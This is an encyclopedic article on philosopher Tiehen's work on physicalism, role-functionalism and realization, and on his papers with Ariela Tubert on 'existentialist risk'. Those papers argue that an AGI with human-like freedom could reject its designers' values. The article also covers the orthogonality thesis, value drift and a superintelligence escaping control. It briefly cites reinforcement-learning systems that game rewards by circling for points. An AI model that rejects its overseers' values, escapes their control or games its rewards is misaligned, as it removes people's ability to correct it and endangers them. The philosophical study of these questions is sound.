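A role-functionalist can deny that pain is a physical property and still be a physicalist, because physicalism allows for properties that are not physical, provided that they are nothing over and above the physical. For years, philosophers usually explained this phrase through supervenience. Tiehen's survey uses a version from Jackson, on which physicalism is true just in case every minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in every respect. A minimal duplicate contains only what it needs to match our world physically, which excludes nonphysical additions such as ghosts.

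Role-functionalism passes this test, because a physical duplicate of our world would have the same nerve fibers with the same causes and effects, and so the same pains. Property dualism fails it, because it holds that a physical duplicate could lack consciousness. The role-functionalist is therefore a physicalist, even though functional properties are not themselves physical.

Most philosophers agree that physicalism requires supervenience, although Barbara Montero has argued that it may not. The main dispute is whether supervenience is enough. On Moore's view, two situations alike in every natural respect must also be alike morally, so goodness supervenes on the natural facts. Yet goodness, as Moore conceives it, is something beyond those facts. Emergentists, similarly, hold that new mental properties appear when matter becomes complex enough. If they also hold that the laws of nature could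 not have been different, their view implies that no physical duplicate of our world could lack those properties. Yet emergentism is a standard example of a view that physicalists reject.

Terence Horgan, Kim and others conclude that a physicalist must also be able to explain why supervenience holds. Blog of the APA's *Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018) compares unexplained supervenience with the unexplained laws linking mind and body that count against dualism. If a physicalist says that a certain brain state must come with a certain feeling and that nothing explains why, it is hard to see how this improves on dualism. However, Howell has defended supervenience against the example from emergentism. On the example from Moore, Thomas Polger argues that the objectionable part of Moore's view is the moral properties themselves, not their unexplained link to the natural ones.

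Some philosophers appeal instead to grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever it holds in virtue of. In Kit Fine's example, the set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does, and not vice versa. Physicalism would then be the view that everything is either physical or grounded in the physical. The survey reports two worries. A follower of Moore could say that natural facts ground moral ones, so the new definition may have the same problem as supervenience. Philosophers also often treat grounding as a basic notion that they cannot analyze, whereas the leading accounts of realization offer an analysis.

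Realization seems to explain supervenience, because whatever has a state that plays the pain role has pain. But philosophers disagree about what realization is. Shoemaker holds that pain has fewer powers to cause things than its realizers do, but more ways of being caused. In the 2019 paper, Tiehen tests this view by considering a device that triggers one realizer of pain, P1, but not another, P2. If pains realized by P2 can be caused by the device, they have a power that P2 lacks, so they seem to be something over and above P2, as Brian McLaughlin had pointed out. If they can't, pains differ in what can cause them, and there may be no general laws about the causes of pain. Tiehen finds this hard to accept, since medical researchers study the causes of chronic pain as well as its effects.

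Tiehen's solution is to consider only the powers that belong to the definition of pain, such as the power to cause winces. Any physical type with those powers, along with others of its own, realizes pain. Pain can have further powers that depend on what realizes it, but these don't affect what counts as a realizer. This account works only if pain has a functional definition, so a physicalist who doubts that it has one needs another explanation of why the mental supervenes on the physical.

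## The work with Ariela Tubert on AI and value alignment

Ariela Tubert, Tiehen's co-author on four papers about AI, majored in computer science and philosophy at New York University. Tubert completed a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2005, two years before Tiehen did. According to a University of Puget Sound staff profile, Tubert specializes in moral philosophy, the philosophy of action and the philosophy of AI, and regularly teaches a course on existentialism.

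Tubert wrote about AI before publishing on it with Tiehen. "Ethical Machines?" appeared in the *Seattle University Law Review* in 2018. Tubert also published a chapter on Nietzsche that year and, in 2023, a paper on how people reason about life-changing decisions, which PhilPeople lists as "Existential choices and practical reasoning". Tubert's annual course on moral philosophy ends with students discussing what principles they would program into an AI system to make it behave ethically.

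Tiehen and Tubert have shared the Dolliver Professorship since 2022. As part of the professorship, Tubert co-directed a faculty seminar on the humanities and AI. Tubert has since led the development of an interdisciplinary programme on AI and human values at the university, due to start in autumn 2026.

### The grant and the book

In August 2023 the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) awarded $147,840 for a co-authored book, "Robot Existentialism: Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Rationality". NEH's *Announcing New ODH Awards (August 2023)* (2023) lists Tubert as project director and Tiehen as co-director. The award came from the programme Dangers and Opportunities of Technology: Perspectives from the Humanities, which made 16 awards that month, six of them to collaborative teams. The university calls it a "Collaborative Research Grant", which is not NEH's name for it.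 In a later summary of its grants in Washington State, NEH (2024) lists the book's subjects as human agency, personal identity, the philosophy of mind, practical reason and ethics.

It is unclear whether the grant ran its full course. NEH ended a large share of its grants in April 2025, when the Puget Sound award was more than a year and a half old. The State News' *'Wholesale slaughter'* (2025) put the total at more than 1,000 grants and fellowships, worth about $428 million, and The Daily Princetonian (2026) counted over 1,200 affected researchers, but these totals don't show what happened to the Puget Sound award. Tubert's profile, which lists courses for spring 2027, still describes "Robot Existentialism" as a book project.

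### What rationality leaves out

In the University of Puget Sound's 2023 announcement of the grant, Tiehen said that AI researchers often define intelligence as rationality, so that building an intelligent machine means building one that follows the principles of decision theory and statistics. He thinks this definition omits a "non-rational element that is essential to our own human intelligence and agency".

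According to decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. The agent calculates this by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The theory does not specify which outcomes the agent should value.

Jean-Paul Sartre's 1945 lecture on existentialism gives a well-known example of a choice that such a calculation cannot settle. During the German occupation of France, one of Sartre's students had to choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying with his mother, who depended on him. Sartre thought that no moral system could settle the matter. The student also could not settle it by checking whether he loved his mother enough to stay, because staying was part of what would make that true. Existentialists think that people choose their deepest values in this way and can choose again.

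Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, describe AI research much as Tiehen does. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that the field builds optimizing machines and feeds objectives into them. In the formal models they discuss, the objective stays the same however good the machine becomes at reaching it. But they also cite Olav Vassend's point that nothing in decision theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities. The element Tiehen finds missing may therefore be absent from the usual models but compatible with decision theory.

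Tiehen's description also fits a chess program, which pursues an objective, better than it fits a language model. Developers first train language models to predict human writing, including a great deal by people who are unsure what they value.

The other statement appears in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Biden Admin Shells Out Millions For Robot Existentialism Study, TikTok Folk Theories*. Tiehen said that building machines "fully intelligent in the way that humans are" would inevitably carry the risk that they might reject human values and develop their own, which could be dangerous for us. He added, perhaps not entirely seriously, that the project might save the world.

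### The argument for existentialist risk

Tiehen and Tubert's paper "Existentialist Risk and Value Misalignment" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) is about the risk that an AI with human-like freedom will reject the values it was given. They call this "existentialist risk", a play on "existential risk", the usual term for a threat to humanity's survival.

Tubert and Tiehen discussed the idea on a podcast with Reid Blackman, in an episode that Metacast's *Existentialist Risk* (2024) dates to June of that year. Blackman, in *Existentialist Risk*, gives a short summary of their argument. Together with Tiehen's statement about human-like machines, it suggests the following steps:

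1. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have intellectual abilities as broad as a human's.
2. Anything with those abilities has the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values others gave it.
3. Therefore, an AGI could reject the values its designers gave it.
4. Therefore, its designers cannot guarantee value alignment, the match between its values and theirs.

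Another of Sartre's examples helps explain the second step. A craftsman makes a paper knife with its purpose already in mind, whereas a person exists first and settles on a purpose later. An AI system starts out like the paper knife, because its designers decide what it is for. But if it can think about nearly anything, it can presumably ask whether its own values are worth having. It would not answer that question by saying that its designers gave it those values, just as an adult would not answer it by saying that their parents taught them theirs.

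Blackman summarizes the conclusion more strongly, saying that it is impossible to align an AGI's moral values with ours. In his own statement, Tiehen mentions only an inevitable risk. The argument does not establish impossibility, because an AGI that was free to change its values might still keep the ones it started with, just as many people keep their childhood religion for life though they are free to abandon it. An AGI that rejected our values also would not have to be dangerous, since it might come to care mainly about something harmless, such as number theory.

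Even the weaker conclusion matters if the system is powerful. We accept that we can't guarantee our children's values, but no single child is likely to be able to overpower everyone else.

### The orthogonality thesis

The second step seems to conflict with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a well-known idea in the study of AI risk. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than any human) has the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything, including us, into paperclips.

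The orthogonality thesis seems to count against Tubert and Tiehen, although it may at first look like support, since an AGI that can choose its own values could end up with almost any, including terrible ones. The thesis covers good goals too. If any goal can go with human-level intelligence, then so, it seems, can the goal of always serving human values. An AGI with that goal would be as intelligent as we are and would have no inclination to reject what its designers gave it.

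Müller and Cannon think the thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal, which can serve any goal. General intelligence, the broader kind that humans have, includes the ability to reflect on goals. A human brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see this as pointless and stop. They ask what would prevent a superintelligence from doing the same, and consider four possible answers: it could not reflect on its goals, it could but never would, it would reflect but never change them, or it would change them but not act on the new ones. They reply that humans sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so anyone who denies this of a general intelligence needs a new argument.

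This supports the second step, but Müller and Cannon use it to argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI fails. That case needs a machine with enough general intelligence to escape our control but not enough to question a goal like making paperclips. Tubert and Tiehen, by contrast, see a risk in the ability to question goals.

The disagreement depends on how reliably reflection improves values, because the more reliably it does, the less alarming existentialist risk is. Müller and Cannon say that humans can reach ethical insight by reflecting, and if a machine could too, reflection might make it safer. If Sartre was right, there is no correct answer to find, and a machine with good values is as free to give them up as a machine with bad ones. Tiehen's "non-rational element" fits Sartre's view better.

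### Ability and motive

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the orthogonality thesis by distinguishing the ability to revise a goal from a motive to do so. A superintelligence might be excellent at moral reasoning and write good ethics papers, yet not care about doing what is right. If all it wants is paperclips, it could reconsider its goal, but changing it would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so it has no reason to change.

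The same reasoning is reassuring when applied to an AGI with good values. A system that cared about human welfare would expect people to be worse off if it stopped caring, so it would have a reason to keep its values even if it had all the freedom that Tubert and Tiehen describe.

Humans seem to be a counterexample, since we do change our final goals. One of Dung's two replies is that our final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is not a very convincing reply to an existentialist. People on hunger strike still feel hungry, but they have decided that something else matters more, which is the sort of thing existentialists mean by choosing a value. If only the drives count as final goals, people can transform their lives completely without changing any final goal, and an AI that did the same could still be dangerous.

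Dung's other reply is that AI systems may differ from us. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the developers choose what to reward and the system learns to do whatever earns the most reward. They can train a system to pursue almost any reward very competently. Some video game systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. In these cases, the goal seems to be independent of the skill. Dung leaves open whether this would also hold for a system that could handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world. If only certain rewards can produce such a system, its abilities would limit what its goals could be.

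That would be a problem for the orthogonality thesis, but it would not by itself support Tubert and Tiehen's argument. Their argument requires that broad intelligence bring the freedom to change goals, not a particular set of goals.

Dung's argument also works best for a machine with a single goal. As Müller and Cannon point out, people often reflect on their goals because two of them conflict. A paperclip maximizer never has this problem, but an AI with human values would have it all the time. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the example of avoiding harm. People disagree about whether drugs, junk food and abortion count as harmful, so even this apparently simple value does not settle what a system should do. An aligned AGI would often have to decide which of its values mattered more, or what one of them meant. These decisions would not amount to rejecting its values, but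 a long series of them could take the system far from what its designers intended.

Values might also change without any decision. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that an AGI's values could shift as it learns from a complex environment, and concludes that a universally aligned AGI is no more realistic than a universally aligned human being. This conclusion is close to Tubert and Tiehen's but assumes much less, since the machine need not be free. Dung's point about motives does not answer it, because an agent can drift away from a goal without wanting to. Tubert and Tiehen's argument, if it holds, would still add something. A designer might hope to prevent drift by freezing the system's values after training, but on their view this would take away part of what makes a human-like intelligence human-like.

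*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the orthogonality thesis on different grounds, arguing that it does not apply to real-world intelligence because of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts are relevant to a situation. If so, the thesis does not undermine the second step. But the paper uses this argument against the standard scenario of existential risk, so it offers little support for the idea that an AGI would be dangerous.

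Tiehen's complaint about rationality suggests the most direct reply to Bostrom. The second step is false if intelligence is only skill at reaching goals, because a machine could have that skill and never question its goals. The step is much more plausible if intelligence is what humans have, including the non-rational part. But the argument then covers fewer machines. Tiehen's 2023 statement was about machines that are intelligent *in the way that humans are*, and a company might build a system that could do every intellectual task a human can without being intelligent in that way.

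Müller and Cannon raise a doubt about whether this is possible, since a system that could deal with the whole world would seem to need to understand agents and their ethical reflections. But understanding how people question their values is different from questioning one's own. The argument for existentialist risk needs a reason to think that a machine with abilities as broad as ours could not understand such questioning without also questioning its own values.

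### Moral revolutions and artificial love

The two had already written about alignment in "Value Alignment, Human Enhancement, and Moral Revolutions" (*Inquiry*, 2023). Human enhancement is the use of technology to improve people's abilities or character. A moral revolution is a large change in a society's values, such as the one that turned much of the world against slavery.

Moral revolutions pose a problem for anyone who wants AI to share our values. An AI system aligned with the prevailing values of a slaveholding society would have helped to keep people enslaved. We may be making comparable mistakes now, and if so, a perfectly aligned system would help us continue them. According to the University of Puget Sound profile, Tubert's recent articles also address the limitations of AI models as moral advisers. An adviser that only reflected its users' present values would be of little help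 to people who needed to change them.

"Authentic Artificial Love" (*Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*, 2025) is about romantic chatbots. According to its abstract, people often want partners who share their moral, political and religious values. A chatbot seems ideal for this, because a company can design it to agree with its user about everything. In a social media post about the paper, Tubert (2025) said that authentic love requires a capacity for value misalignment. If a chatbot's values are locked in to match the user's, the love is inauthentic and the AI partner is treated as a tool.

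The claim is about a capacity, so couples don't have to disagree to satisfy it. Two people might share every political opinion for fifty years even though either could have changed their mind. The chatbot could not have changed its mind, so its agreement is not evidence of what it thinks of the user's opinions.

One can object that some people's values are also more or less fixed. Someone with a very strict upbringing may be unable to give up the family religion, and we would not usually conclude that this person's spouse is in love with a tool. The difference may be that nobody fixed the person's values to please the spouse. If so, the problem is partly that the chatbot's values were fixed to please the user. A chatbot with permanent values that did not depend on the user's might be a better candidate for love, since it could at least disagree with the user.

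The paper presents a more favorable view of the freedom to reject our values, the capacity that makes an AGI risky. This freedom is dangerous in a powerful machine, but a machine without it could not be a real partner. Someone who wanted both safety and authentic love from AI would have to trade some of one for the other, although a chatbot with little power over the world might be free without being very dangerous. Tiehen accepts a similar trade in the paper on the IKEA effect, where thinking for oneself can be worth a few mistakes.

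### Superintelligent zombies

The most recent joint paper, "Superintelligent Zombies" (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2026), turns from values to consciousness and argues that consciousness becomes less likely past a certain threshold of intelligence. Because the thesis concerns only systems above that threshold, it is compatible with the fact that humans are more intelligent than insects and also seem more likely to be conscious. It is also compatible with functionalism, provided that great intelligence does not require the particular causes and effects that make a state conscious.

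The thesis complicates the argument about existentialist risk, because Sartre thought that only conscious beings are free. If he is right and superintelligent machines are probably not conscious, then they probably lack the freedom to choose their own values, and existentialist risk would be greatest from machines of roughly human intelligence. In Blackman's summary, however, freedom depends on an *intellectual* capacity, which a machine without consciousness might have. In that case, a superintelligence could reject our values and replace them with its own without being conscious.
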